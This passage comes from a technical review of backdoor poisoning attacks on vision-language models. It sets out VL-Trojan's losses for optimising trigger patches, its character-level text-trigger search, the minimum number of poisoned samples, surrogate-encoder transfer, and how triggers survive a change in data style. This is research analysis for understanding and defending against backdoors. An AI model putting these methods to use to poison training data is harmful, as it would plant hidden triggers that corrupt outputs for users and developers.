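The clean model's figure of 0.80 is also evidence that a frozen encoder does not erase ordinary triggers altogether. The figure is only a rough guide, because Bansal and colleagues used a different encoder, trained much less extensively than OpenFlamingo's. But it fits the preprint's finding that Blended reached an ASR of 30.7% on COCO with twice as much poisoned data as in the component tests discussed later. However, ordinary triggers need more data and work less often when the encoder is frozen.

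### The image trigger

The attacker trains a small network, the trigger generator, that turns random noise into a patch. Each round of training puts the patch on a group of $N$ pictures, runs them through CLIP, and adjusts the generator according to the resulting embeddings. CLIP itself does not change. If $v_i$ is the embedding of clean picture $i$, $\hat v_i$ that of the same picture with the patch, and $c_i$ that of its correct caption, the first loss is

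$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\cos(\hat v_i, v_i) + \cos(\hat v_i, c_i)\big]$$

Minimising the first term moves the patched picture away from the original. Minimising the second moves it away from a correct description, which is possible because CLIP places pictures and text in the same space. A patched picture of a car should thus resemble neither the clean picture nor the words "a car". Liang and colleagues did not test the loss without the second term, so it is unclear how much that term adds.

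The second loss brings the patched pictures together:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos(\hat v_i, \hat v_{i+1})$$

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as similarity rises. The sum covers only neighbours in the group (picture 1 with picture 2, picture 2 with picture 3 and so on), which takes less computation than comparing every pair. Liang and colleagues shuffle the poisoned pictures before grouping them, so a picture's neighbours don't depend on its content. The generator minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, $\alpha\mathcal{L}_1 + \beta\mathcal{L}_2$.

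Neither loss includes the target response. The attacker only tries to make the encoder place patched images in their own region of its feature space, not to make a car look like a banana. Instruction tuning then links that region to the banana sentence. The dual-key patch of Walmer and colleagues, by contrast, had to resemble a particular object that the detector could already recognize.

To save computation, Liang and colleagues fit the generator only to the images they plan to poison, which can number a few dozen. The patch still works on thousands of test images that they did not use to design it.

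Two later papers describe VL-Trojan inaccurately. Zhong and colleagues write that its poisoned samples cannot be told apart from benign images in the encoder's embedding space, but $\mathcal{L}_1$ separates the two. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of what connectors learn from poisoned data, describes the poisoned images as visually indistinguishable from benign ones, but neither loss limits how visible the patch is. *BackdoorVLM* correctly describes the method as a universal patch combined with a character-level text trigger.

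CLIP compares a picture with a caption using a summary vector, a single embedding for the whole picture, but Flamingo's resampler takes in a grid of vectors for different parts of the picture. The preprint glosses over this difference, though a patch that isolates the summary vectors doesn't necessarily isolate the grid. The high success rates suggest that enough of the effect carries over, but the losses do not guarantee it.

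### An example in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show what each loss does. In this example, a clean picture of a dog has the embedding (1, 0) and a clean picture of a car has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The example simplifies the arithmetic by giving each caption the same embedding as its picture and both losses a weight of 1. The table compares four imaginary patches.

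| Patch | Patched dog | Patched car | $\mathcal{L}_1$ | $\mathcal{L}_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.92 | −0.40 | 1.52 |
| Clustering only | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.96, 0.28) | 1.90 | −0.50 | 1.40 |
| Separation only | (0, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

The ordinary patch leaves each picture very similar to its original, with a similarity of 0.96. The caption similarity is also 0.96, so $\mathcal{L}_1$, the sum of the two, is 1.92.

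With clustering only, the patched dog and the patched car are at the same point, so $\mathcal{L}_2$ is as low as it can be for two pictures. But that point lies between the clean dog and the clean car, where the clean samples train the model to answer normally.

With separation only, each patched picture is at right angles to its own original, but the patched dog has a similarity of 0.6 to the clean car, and the patched car has the same similarity to the clean dog. $\mathcal{L}_1$ compares each patched picture only with its own original and caption, so it can be low while patched pictures still lie fairly close to other clean ones. The two patched pictures also point in very different directions, so the model would have to learn "banana" separately for each.

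When both losses are low, the patched pictures share a point away from both clean ones. Clustering also improves the separation here. If every patched picture has the same embedding $p$, of length 1, the first half of $\mathcal{L}_1$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(p, v_i) = p \cdot \bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the clean embeddings after scaling each to length 1. Minimising it now moves the patched pictures away from the clean pictures as a group. This may be why the two losses work better together than either does alone.

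### The text trigger

Liang and colleagues choose the text trigger by the same reasoning as $\mathcal{L}_1$. They look for a short string of characters that, when added to an instruction, changes its embedding as much as possible. The search has no clustering term and minimises only the average of $\cos(\hat u_i, u_i)$, where $u_i$ is the embedding of a clean instruction and $\hat u_i$ is the embedding of the same instruction with the string added.

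An attacker can adjust an image patch gradually because pixel values vary almost continuously, but characters are discrete, so the string is built one character at a time using a common method called beam search. The search tries every permitted character, measures how much each changes the embeddings, and keeps the best few. It then extends each of these with every permitted character, keeps the best few again, and continues up to a maximum length. This avoids testing every possible string.

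In a hypothetical example with an alphabet of 50 characters, a maximum of six positions and five strings kept at each step, the search would test 1,300 strings. Testing every six-character string would take more than 15 billion tests. However, the shorter search can miss the best string if its opening characters look unpromising.

Liang and colleagues keep the text trigger short because the instructions are short questions, in which a long string of odd characters would be easy to spot. Searching for this trigger requires only the text encoder's output, not its parameters, so the trigger depends less on access to the victim model. The text trigger complements the image trigger in the black-box setting, where a patch designed on a surrogate encoder often fails.

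The search uses an encoder separate from the language model that later processes the instruction, so the measured change is only a proxy for the effect on the victim model.

### What each component contributes

To see which parts of the design matter, Liang and colleagues tuned the smallest OpenFlamingo model on LADD with 0.25% of the samples poisoned, or about 58 of roughly 23,000. They then tested the resulting models on two sets of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr-30K.

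| Trigger | ASR on COCO | ASR on Flickr-30K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch (BadNets) | 0.66% | 0.10% |
| Image trigger, separation only | 88.96% | 89.30% |
| Image trigger, clustering only | 16.64% | 21.10% |
| Image trigger, both losses | 96.68% | 98.30% |
| Text trigger only | 0.96% | 0.10% |
| Image trigger with both losses, plus text trigger | 97.86% | 98.50% |

Most of the improvement comes from separating poisoned images from clean ones. Liang and colleagues optimised the clustering-only patch against the same encoder, and it still failed on more than four out of five COCO pictures. Distance from clean images therefore seems to matter more than optimisation against the encoder.

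Clustering the poisoned images still helps once they are separated from the clean ones. On COCO, it cut the share of failures from 11.0% to 3.3%. The patch trained only for separation probably also produces some clustering, since every poisoned image carries the same patch and loses part of what made it distinct. This is a guess, because the preprint gives no similarity figures for the individual patches.

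The low poisoning rate helps explain why isolation is an advantage. At a rate of 0.25%, roughly one sample in 400 is poisoned. Liang and colleagues trained on 16 samples at a time, so only about one update in 25 included any poison. With an ordinary patch, the clean updates in between would undo much of what the model had learned from a poisoned sample. If the poisoned images lie in a region with no clean images, few clean samples undo that learning.

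Isolating the poisoned pictures in a cluster reduces interference from clean data and also the number of examples the model needs to generalise. When 58 poisoned pictures are scattered over the embedding space, the model has to find what 58 different cases have in common. If they lie close together, they are more like repetitions of one case, and a new picture with the patch will land near them too.

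The text trigger had almost no effect on its own, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it needs a higher poisoning rate. Adding it to the full image trigger raised the ASR by 1.2 points on COCO and 0.2 on Flickr-30K. They report a single figure for each trigger and no variation between training runs, so gains this small could be due to chance. At this poisoning rate and with access to the victim's encoder, nearly all of the combined trigger's effect comes from the image trigger.

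None of the triggers visibly damaged the model. CIDEr on COCO ranged from 88.0 to 90.1 across the six runs, and the ranking of the scores was unrelated to how well the backdoors worked.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether clean examples in the prompt would weaken the backdoor. OpenFlamingo can use a few captioned pictures to guide its description of a new one. As the number of examples grew, up to four, the ASR of the conventional triggers fell, while VL-Trojan's stayed high. They argue that the examples direct the model towards the content of the picture, which overrides a weak trigger but not one that has already moved the embedding far away. This result fits the case for isolation, although a backdoor whose ASR starts close to 100% can also weaken more before anyone would notice.

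### Separable triggers in LLaVA-1.5

*ProjLens* provides independent evidence from a different architecture, LLaVA-1.5. In its experiments, only the two-layer connector was trainable, and there were ten poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. To test separability after tuning, a small classifier, or probe, was trained to tell triggered images from clean ones by the connector's output.

The published scores are precision and recall. With equal numbers of triggered and clean images, they correspond to the accuracies in the table, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

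| Image trigger | Goal | Probe accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole picture | Refusal | 85% | 91.8% |
| Small patch | Refusal | 52% | 1.5% |
| Noise in one area | Refusal | 45% | 7.7% |
| Colour patch in a fixed position | Added sentence | 82% | 98.3% |
| Icon in a random position | Caption for another picture | 71% | 97.0% |
| Oil-painting style | Removal of safety refusals | 98% | 82.0% |

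The first three rows are the most useful because they share a goal. When the probe did no better than chance, the backdoor largely failed, even at 40 times the poisoning rate used in VL-Trojan's component tests. More poisoned data evidently can't always make up for a trigger that the encoder barely registers.

*ProjLens* concludes that an attack needs separable trigger features to succeed, but its probe examined the connector after poisoned tuning, so the separation could partly result from learning the backdoor. VL-Trojan's component tests are better evidence of cause and effect because the attacker changed the separation before tuning began. The *ProjLens* probe also averaged the vectors from all parts of the picture, which would dilute a small patch. Among the successful backdoors, better separation did not mean a higher ASR. The oil-painting style was the easiest of the four triggers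 to detect and had the lowest ASR, though it also had a different goal.

The language model stayed frozen in these experiments. A language model with billions of trainable parameters might learn a faint signal that a small connector cannot, so isolation probably matters most for models like OpenFlamingo that keep the language model frozen during tuning.

Cosine similarity may also miss part of what makes a trigger work. *ProjLens* finds that poisoned tuning shifts the vectors of clean and triggered images in nearly the same direction, one associated with the target response. The longer the encoder's vector for a part of an image, the larger the shift for that part, with a correlation above 0.95. It proposes that a trigger changes some of these lengths and so shifts the image's vectors far enough to produce the target response. VL-Trojan's losses scale every embedding to length 1, so they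 ignore such changes. If this explanation is right, the connector could separate a triggered image from the clean one even when their embeddings have high cosine similarity.

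## How few poisoned samples VL-Trojan needs

Liang and colleagues planted a working backdoor with as few as 23 poisoned samples, using a trigger fitted to the victim model's visual encoder. An attacker who has to design the trigger on a different encoder is at a disadvantage. In the preprint, they tested that case only with 116 poisoned samples, and the attack depended heavily on the text part of the trigger.

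### Models, data and target

Liang and colleagues attacked OpenFlamingo models with 3, 4 and 9 billion parameters. They tuned the models on one of two subsets of MIMIC-IT: LADD, whose samples ask for a description of a picture, or Spot the Difference, whose samples show two pictures and ask how they differ. Except when varying the amount of poison, they put the trigger into 116 randomly chosen samples, which is 0.5% of LADD and 0.16% of Spot the Difference.

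The poisoned LADD samples had the banana sentence as their response. In Spot the Difference, the patch was on one randomly chosen picture in each poisoned pair, and the response was that only that picture showed a banana.

The test images came from COCO and Flickr-30K. Every published ASR is a multiple of 0.02% on COCO and of 0.1% on Flickr-30K, so the test sets probably had 5,000 and 1,000 images. These sizes make it easy to convert the rates into numbers of failures.

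### Results with 116 samples

The table compares VL-Trojan with the five older image triggers, all with 116 poisoned samples.

| Trigger | LADD, tested on COCO | LADD, tested on Flickr-30K | Spot the Difference, tested on COCO | Spot the Difference, tested on Flickr-30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | 99.82% | 99.90% | 99.98% | 99.90% |
| BadNets | 37.30% | 52.80% | 26.80% | 35.90% |
| Blended | 30.72% | 24.50% | 37.18% | 32.00% |
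| ISSBA | 10.36% | 12.10% | 2.08% | 2.10% |
| FTrojan | 0.78% | 0.10% | 1.42% | 1.20% |
| SIG | 0.88% | 0.20% | 2.32% | 3.40% |

VL-Trojan failed on nine of the 5,000 COCO pictures after tuning on LADD and on one after tuning on Spot the Difference. The second result is more surprising because the model had seen the trigger only in pairs of pictures, with a question about their differences, and was then tested on describing single pictures.

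The older triggers carried over less predictably. BadNets and ISSBA did worse after Spot the Difference than after LADD, while Blended did better on both test sets. The change of task could explain this, but so could the lower poisoning rate, since the same 116 samples were a smaller share of the larger dataset.

Poisoning barely affected captioning of clean images. After tuning on LADD, the backdoored model's CIDEr score on COCO matched that of the model tuned without poison. After tuning on Spot the Difference, the backdoored model scored 104.93 and the unpoisoned model 106.47. The model poisoned with FTrojan also scored 104.93, although its backdoor hardly ever worked, so the small drop probably has little to do with how well a model learns the trigger.

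After tuning on LADD, all six poisoned models outscored the clean one on Flickr-30K, with 44.34 to 47.66 against 43.05. Training on wrong answers about bananas is unlikely to improve a model's captions, so a more plausible explanation is that scores vary by a few points between training runs. If so, the experiment can rule out serious damage but not a loss of one or two points.

The test of clean performance is also limited because it used a different prompt format from the attack test. Liang and colleagues measured ASR with the conversational format they had used for tuning, but they measured CIDEr with OpenFlamingo's captioning format, which contains no instruction. They don't report how often the backdoored model mentions a banana in conversation without a trigger. Frequent false activations would probably have lowered CIDEr too, but a captioning test could miss any that occur only in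 the conversational format.

### From 116 samples down to 23

Liang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on LADD from 0.1% (23 samples) to 1% (about 230), using the 3-billion-parameter model. At 0.1%, VL-Trojan's ASR was still over 80%, while the older triggers' ASRs were close to zero.

A smaller number of poisoned samples is harder to find. If someone checks a random 1% of LADD by hand, about 230 samples, the chance of coming across at least one poisoned sample is about 69% when the dataset contains 116 of them and about 21% when it contains 23.

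However, 23 is the lowest number of poisoned samples that Liang and colleagues tried, and the backdoor still worked on most inputs. The minimum could be lower if the attacker accepts a success rate of 50%, for example. Making the backdoor work nearly every time takes more samples. The component tests used about 58 poisoned samples and gave an ASR of 97.86% on COCO, which is 107 failures in 5,000. Doubling the number of poisoned samples to 116 cut the failures to nine.

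The ordinary BadNets patch only starts to work between 58 and 116 poisoned samples, where its ASR on COCO rose from 0.66% to 37.30%. Even with 116 samples, it did much worse than VL-Trojan did with 23, about a fifth as many.

Liang and colleagues trained the model on the tuning data three times, so the 23 poisoned samples gave it 69 exposures to the trigger over about 4,300 updates.

Liang and colleagues also report that clean performance declined as the poisoning rate rose, and attribute this to the growing number of wrong responses. Their published scores give little support for this decline at low rates, though it is reasonable to expect at high ones. The CIDEr score on COCO fell from 90.12 at a rate of 0.25% to 87.19 at 0.5%, but only to the level of the unpoisoned model.

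### Without the victim's encoder

In the black-box tests, the attacker designs the trigger on a surrogate encoder. Liang and colleagues tried three versions of CLIP as the surrogate. ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 have the same general design as the victim's ViT-L/14, but the first is smaller and the second is larger. The third surrogate, RN50, is a convolutional network, an older and quite different kind of image model. They tuned the victim on LADD with 116 poisoned samples and tested it on COCO.

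| Encoder used to design the trigger | Image trigger only | Image and text triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the victim's) | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10% | 97.72% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.68% | 99.64% |
| RN50 | 64.62% | 99.78% |

With the victim's own encoder, the image trigger works about as well alone as with the text trigger. Adding the text trigger lowered the ASR by six pictures in 5,000, which is too few to be meaningful.

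The patches from the other two ViT encoders were nearly useless by themselves. They did far worse than the BadNets patch, which had an ASR of 37.30% with the same amount of poisoned data and no optimisation. Optimising a patch on the wrong encoder can therefore work less well than using an unoptimised one. Liang and colleagues plot the victim's embeddings and find that pictures with patches from surrogate encoders are not well separated from clean ones.

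The best surrogate was RN50, whose patch worked on nearly two thirds of the pictures even though it least resembles the victim's encoder. This is odd, because one might expect patches to transfer best between similar designs, and Liang and colleagues don't explain it. Three surrogates with one reported result each are too few to conclude that convolutional networks are generally good surrogates.

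Adding the text trigger raised the ASR above 97% for all three surrogates. The attacker had also designed the text trigger on surrogate models, so this result shows that it transfers much better than the image trigger.

All three surrogates and the victim's encoder belong to the CLIP family. An attacker targeting a proprietary model may not know whether its encoder is a version of CLIP. The experiment doesn't test that harder case, although not knowing the encoder might matter little for an attack that relies mainly on text.

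### A separate threshold for each part

The surrogate tests used twice as much poisoned data as the component tests, in which the text trigger alone had failed. The table compares the LADD results. Those for 58 and 116 samples are for COCO, but the preprint doesn't specify the test set for the 23-sample result.

| Trigger | 23 samples | 58 samples | 116 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text, victim's encoder known | over 80% | 97.86% | 99.82% |
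| Image only, victim's encoder known | not reported | 96.68% | 99.94% |
| Image and text, surrogate encoder | not reported | not reported | 97.72–99.78% |
| Image only, surrogate encoder | not reported | not reported | 0.68–64.62% |
| Text only | not reported | 0.96% | not reported |
| Ordinary patch (BadNets) | near zero | 0.66% | 37.30% |

With 116 poisoned samples, the ViT-H/14 patch almost never worked alone, but it almost always worked together with the text trigger. The text trigger seems to have been responsible for the attack's success. If so, it needs somewhere between 58 and 116 samples, while a patch fitted to the victim's encoder probably needs no more than a few dozen. This is an inference, because Liang and colleagues did not report results for the text trigger alone with 116 samples.

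The BadNets results give some reason for doubt. With 58 poisoned samples, the text trigger did about as poorly as the BadNets patch, and doubling the number of samples raised the patch's ASR only to 37.30%. If the text trigger had improved at the same pace, it would account for well under half of the successes in the surrogate tests. So either the model learns the text trigger much more abruptly than the BadNets patch, or the seemingly useless patches help.

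A patch that fails alone could still help, as the linear detector from the discussion of feature isolation illustrates. Let $\Delta_{\text{img}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{txt}}$ be the changes that the two parts of the trigger make to the detector's input, in separate coordinates. Each exposure to a poisoned sample moves the weights a small step in the direction of both changes. If $\eta$ is the step size and clean samples undo none of the progress, then $k$ exposures raise the log-odds of "banana" on a triggered input by about

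$$\eta k \left( \|\Delta_{\text{img}}\|^2 + \|\Delta_{\text{txt}}\|^2 \right)$$

Suppose that the log-odds have to rise by eight before "banana" is the most probable answer. If the patch contributes three and the text six, a model trained on either part alone would almost never output "banana", but a model trained on both almost always would. If the patch contributes nothing and the text nine, the combined trigger works just as well. An ASR near zero therefore doesn't show whether a part contributes nothing or slightly too little.

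Testing the text trigger alone with 116 samples would show whether the black-box attack needs the image patch. If the text trigger reached about 99%, the attack would in effect be a text backdoor, and the patch would add almost nothing. A low rate would mean that the two parts succeed only together. The first outcome seems more likely because *BackdoorVLM* found that the text part usually dominates a combined trigger, but the language models it tested were trainable, and OpenFlamingo's is not.

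For the same reason, the 23-sample figure should not be applied to an attacker who lacks the victim's encoder. If the text trigger needs more than 58 poisoned samples to work, a black-box attack with 23 would probably fail unless the surrogate happens to produce a patch that transfers.

### Model size and examples in the prompt

VL-Trojan had a high ASR on all three sizes of OpenFlamingo. For most of the triggers tested, the ASR was higher on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 3-billion one, and Liang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. They compare these two models because both use language models from the MPT family, with about seven billion and one billion parameters respectively.

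However, the two models differ in more than size. Gao and colleagues inserted cross-attention at every layer of the smaller language model but only at every fourth layer of the larger one. Of the two models that Liang and colleagues list, only the smaller one uses a language model that had already been tuned to follow written instructions. Any of these differences could affect how easily a model learns a backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter model, which uses a language model from another family, also doesn't fit the pattern, because some triggers, including BadNets, worked better on it than on the largest model.

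Liang and colleagues also tested VL-Trojan's resistance to clean examples in the prompt with at most four examples. Gao and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo with up to 32. On COCO, every model captioned better with 32 examples than with four, although on Flickr-30K the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did worse. The instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model's CIDEr score on COCO was 74.4 without captioned examples, 82.7 with four and 94.8 with 32. Users who want good captions may therefore have reason to supply many more than four, and it is unclear whether the backdoor would still work if they did.

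### The choice and length of the target response

Using only 23 poisoned samples, Liang and colleagues replaced the banana in the target response with a turtle, a tiger, a telephone, a chair or a bicycle, and found that the choice of object affected the ASR. The ASR of over 80% therefore applies to the banana, and another target might need more poisoned data to reach it.

VL-Trojan also tests targets of different lengths, from the single word "banana" to a six-word phrase about a ripe banana on a table. The attack success rate tended to fall as the target grew longer. The paper doesn't state whether a long target counted as a success only if every word appeared. If it did, each extra word added another chance to fail. With a 97% chance of getting each word right, the model would produce the complete six-word phrase only 83% of the time. If the word "banana" was enough, the model must have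 learned the longer responses less well.

Either way, the trend suggests that the figure of 23 samples may not hold for other targets. An advertisement or a false description of a scene is usually longer than one noun, so it may take more samples to plant. But "banana" was an arbitrary target that contradicted almost every picture. A target closer to what the model would have written anyway might need fewer, though Liang and colleagues did not test one.

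### How far the sample counts can be trusted

The preprint reports no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. The gap between 99.82% and 37.30% in the main comparison is too large to put down to luck, but the result at 23 samples could depend on which pictures the attacker happened to poison and when they came up in training. Another run might give an ASR of 60% or 95%. Results with few poisoned samples also varied in the BadSem experiments of Zhong and colleagues, where 50 poisoned samples worked far better in one run than in another with less clean data.

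Gao and colleagues averaged their evaluations of OpenFlamingo over three random seeds. The seeds changed only the examples in the prompt, so the averages don't show how much a backdoor varies between training runs.

The model was trained on the data three times, so the counts are also a little smaller than they would be for a developer who uses the data only once. In a single pass, an attacker would need 69 samples to match the number of exposures that 23 gave here. The number needed for the same effect is probably lower, because 69 different pictures teach a model more about a trigger than 23 pictures shown three times. Liang and colleagues did not vary the number of passes, so the size of the difference is unknown.

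Both tuning sets were small, with about 23,000 samples in LADD and 72,500 in Spot the Difference. 116 poisoned samples were enough in both, even though they made up less than a third as large a share of Spot the Difference, which is mildly encouraging for an attacker. But both results are so close to 100% that one dataset could be considerably harder to poison without the difference being visible, and Liang and colleagues varied the amount of poison only on LADD. These experiments therefore don't show whether 23 samples would still work in Spot the Difference, let alone in a dataset of 665,000.

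Every model attacked in the preprint was an OpenFlamingo model with the same frozen encoder and a frozen language model. Liang (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision Language Models from Domain Shift*, instead examined how well triggers work when training and test data differ. *BackdoorVLM* retested VL-Trojan on LLaVA-1.5 and found an ASR of at least 98.6% for four of five goals. However, it used about 200 poisoned samples and made every component trainable. Both conditions make the attack easier, so the result doesn't confirm that VL-Trojan works at the lowest sample counts.

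Unlike the preprint, the journal version by Liang and colleagues claims that the attack is robust across model architectures as well as sizes. It also links to public code, so other researchers can repeat the 23-sample run and add the missing text-only run.

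## Poisoning when training and test data differ

A data-level attacker chooses the poisoned samples but not the pictures and questions that users later give the model. In the VL-Trojan experiments, both the training and the test pictures were ordinary photographs. In a study for the 2025 computer vision conference CVPR, Liang examined what happens when training and test pictures differ. The attacker in this study supplies a tuning set and knows nothing about the test data. When the picture style changed, some backdoors that had worked almost every time failed on most inputs, while others were barely affected.

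### Six altered copies of one dataset

Liang made six altered copies of LADD, the set of about 23,000 image descriptions used for VL-Trojan. Each copy differs from the original only in its pictures, its questions or its answers.

| What changed | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Expressionism: vivid colours, simplified shapes | Realism: cold, muted colours, fine detail |
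| Questions | Longer | Shorter |
| Answers | At least 100 words longer | At most 20 words |

The image generator Stable Diffusion restyled the pictures at medium strength, which kept some features of the originals. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the text without changing its meaning. For example, a question about what scene the picture depicts became "Describe the picture."

To measure how much each copy differed from the original, Liang used CLIP to score how well every picture matched its text, then compared the score distributions using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It was about 0.6 for the restyled pictures, 0.4 for the rewritten questions and below 0.3 for the rewritten answers.

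Liang then tuned the smallest OpenFlamingo model on a poisoned copy of this unusual data and tested it on ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr-30K, which represent a user's pictures. Most runs poisoned 5% of the data, or about 1,150 samples, and the target was again a sentence about a banana.

### The ten attacks

Liang sorts the triggers by what they depend on. A fixed trigger is the same for every input and every model, a content-dependent one changes with the input, and a model-fitted one is optimised against a model.

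| Type | Image triggers | Text triggers | Combined triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | BadNets (small patch), Blended (faint noise over the whole picture) | TextBadNets (scattered nonsense words), AddSent (an irrelevant sentence) | |
| Content-dependent | LowFrequency (altered coarse patterns), WaNet (slight warping) | StyleBkd (question rewritten in Shakespearean style) | |
| Model-fitted | InputAware (a different pattern for each picture) | GCG (a string found by gradient search) | DualKey |

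DualKey is the dual-key attack of Walmer and colleagues, refitted to CLIP.

### The generalisation score

The study measures how well a backdoor survives the change with a score called ASR-G. If $A_k$ is the success rate on the attacker's data and $A_t$ the rate on the user's data, the published formula is

$$\text{ASR-G} = \min\left[1 + \frac{A_k - A_t}{\max(A_k, A_t)},\; 1\right]$$

This can't be right if taken literally, because a backdoor that works on 100% of the attacker's data and 10% of the user's would score 1.9, which the cap reduces to a perfect 1.

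An earlier version of the study by Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, defines the two rates differently. Both come from the same test pictures but from different models, one poisoned through the altered data and the other through the original data. With these definitions, the formula reduces to a ratio:

$$\text{ASR-G} = \min\left[\frac{A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{original}}},\; 1\right]$$

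The published scores match this calculation. For example, BadNets had an ASR of 7.68% on COCO after training on Expressionism and 99.52% after training on the original data. The ratio is 0.077, and the published score is 0.08. The main exception is LowFrequency on Expressionism, which has a published score of 0.73 on both test sets. Dividing LowFrequency's ASRs by WaNet's original ASRs gives that score. Dividing them by LowFrequency's own original ASRs gives 0.57 on COCO and 0.63 on Flickr-30K.

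A weak attack can still have a high ASR-G. When Liang trained with shortened questions, StyleBkd succeeded on only 23.52% of Flickr-30K inputs but had an ASR-G of 0.93, because its success rate had been nearly as low to begin with.

### A change of picture style

The table shows ASRs on COCO at a poisoning rate of 5%. The figures for the original data come from the 2024 preprint by Liang and colleagues.

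| Attack | Original data | Expressionism | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.82% | 99.20% | 98.42% |
| BadNets | 99.52% | 7.68% | 14.32% |
| LowFrequency | 90.52% | 51.48% | 1.00% |
| DualKey | 76.72% | 97.36% | 39.94% |
| WaNet | 70.22% | 0.84% | 0.86% |
| InputAware | 53.20% | 32.70% | 7.50% |

Captioning quality declined much less than backdoor effectiveness did. The BadNets model's CIDEr score on clean COCO images fell from about 89 to 83.

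Liang concludes that triggers generalise better when they are distinctive and don't depend on a particular model or dataset. The results only partly support this. BadNets and Blended both use fixed triggers, yet BadNets collapsed while Blended lost almost nothing. GCG, whose trigger is fitted to a model, was among the best at surviving changes in question wording. The strength of the signal may matter more than the type of trigger. Blended's noise covers the whole picture, so it probably changes the embedding substantially whatever the image style, while BadNets' small patch leaves most of the picture untouched.

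Blended was also the strongest image trigger on the original data. Liang and colleagues measured its ASR on COCO as 44.88% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 23 samples, and 92.10% at 0.5%. These figures are much higher than those from the VL-Trojan experiments, where Blended reached only 30.72% at 0.5% and close to zero at 0.1%, even though both tests used LADD and OpenFlamingo. The gap could be due to the strength of the overlay or to the responses, since the later test used 80 different banana sentences instead of one. Either way, VL-Trojan's advantage with few poisoned samples depends a lot on how well the experimenters set up the older attacks.

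Liang also claims that Realism does more damage than Expressionism because it differs more from the original data. Realism did more damage to LowFrequency, InputAware and DualKey, but less to BadNets. The two styles also had nearly identical Kolmogorov-Smirnov values (0.604 and 0.597), so these values don't support the explanation.

### A few ordinary pictures restore the patch

Liang mixed the original and restyled training sets in different proportions and measured BadNets' attack success rate (ASR) on COCO. BadNets failed only when every training picture was in the new style.

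| Altered share of the training set | Expressionism | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.58% | 91.30% |
| 90% | 92.63% | 85.96% |
| 98% | 87.56% | 44.50% |
| 100% | 7.68% | 14.32% |

In a set of 23,000, the 2% of original pictures would be about 460. If Liang poisoned the original and restyled pictures at the same 5% rate, only 23 poisoned samples were original pictures. With 23 poisoned samples in the original data, BadNets had an ASR of just 0.66%. So the model must have learned the patch mostly from the restyled samples, while the few original ones helped it respond to the patch outside the new style.

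Liang used RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of a picture to find which ones affect the model's output. When the model had been trained only on restyled pictures, the patch in an ordinary photograph still had some effect on the output, but the rest of the picture had more.

Real tuning sets usually mix many sources, so a complete change of style is an extreme case. An attacker is more likely to add a few restyled poisoned pictures to a mostly ordinary set. Liang didn't test this case, in which the model could learn the style as the trigger and ignore the patch, since only poisoned pictures would have that style.

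DualKey's mixing results are erratic. Its ASR was 76.72% on the original data, fell to 1.20% when 20% of the pictures were Expressionist, and rose to 99.34% when 98% were. With Realism, it fell from 91.20% at an 80% share to 1.24% at 98%, then rose to 39.94% at 100%. No simple effect of style would produce this pattern, so much of it is probably variation between training runs. Because each setting has only one result, only the large and consistent contrasts, such as the one between Blended and BadNets, are reliable.

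In a smaller test, Liang kept the style unchanged and added noise, motion blur, a brightness change or snow to the test pictures. Blended's ASR stayed at 95% or higher. LowFrequency's dropped to 3% with noise or snow and to 50% with blur, and InputAware's stayed between 22% and 24%.

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reports high success rates on LLaVA even when both the pictures and the triggers were absent from training. However, new pictures and triggers are a different challenge from a new style.

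### Longer and rarer text triggers

Changing the wording of questions barely weakened most text triggers. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Liang found ASRs between 96.9% and 100% on Flickr-30K for every text attack except StyleBkd, whether the training questions were longer or shorter than usual. StyleBkd's ASR was 13.44% after training on longer questions and 23.52% after training on shorter ones. StyleBkd has no fixed trigger string, and a language model may treat a slightly archaic question as an ordinary paraphrase.

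The differences between text triggers are clearer when less of the data is poisoned. Liang compared several triggers on the original data at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 116 samples.

| Text trigger | Length | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| TextBadNets | 6 characters | 4.78% |
| AddSent | 12 characters | 51.28% |
| TextBadNets, longer version | 12 characters | 54.38% |
| GCG, with rare symbols | 6 characters | over 99% |

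Liang concludes that longer triggers work better and that rare symbols work best, perhaps because they almost never appear in the clean training data. This is plausible, because clean samples then do nothing to weaken the link between the symbols and the target response. But the longer TextBadNets trigger also uses six different nonsense words instead of three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. And GCG's string was optimised, unlike the nonsense words. Testing a random string of equally rare symbols would show how much of the GCG string's success is due to rarity.

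GCG's string worked without an image trigger, on the same dataset and with about as many poisoned samples as VL-Trojan's black-box attacks. This makes it more plausible that the text part of the trigger was mainly responsible for those attacks' success.

### Competition between the trigger and the picture

When Liang changed the answers in the training data, most backdoors worked as well as before or better. WaNet's ASR on Flickr-30K, for example, rose from 81.3% to over 96% with both longer and shorter answers. The exceptions were StyleBkd, which hardly worked, and InputAware, which improved with longer answers on Flickr-30K but fell from 48.4% to 26.1% with shorter ones.

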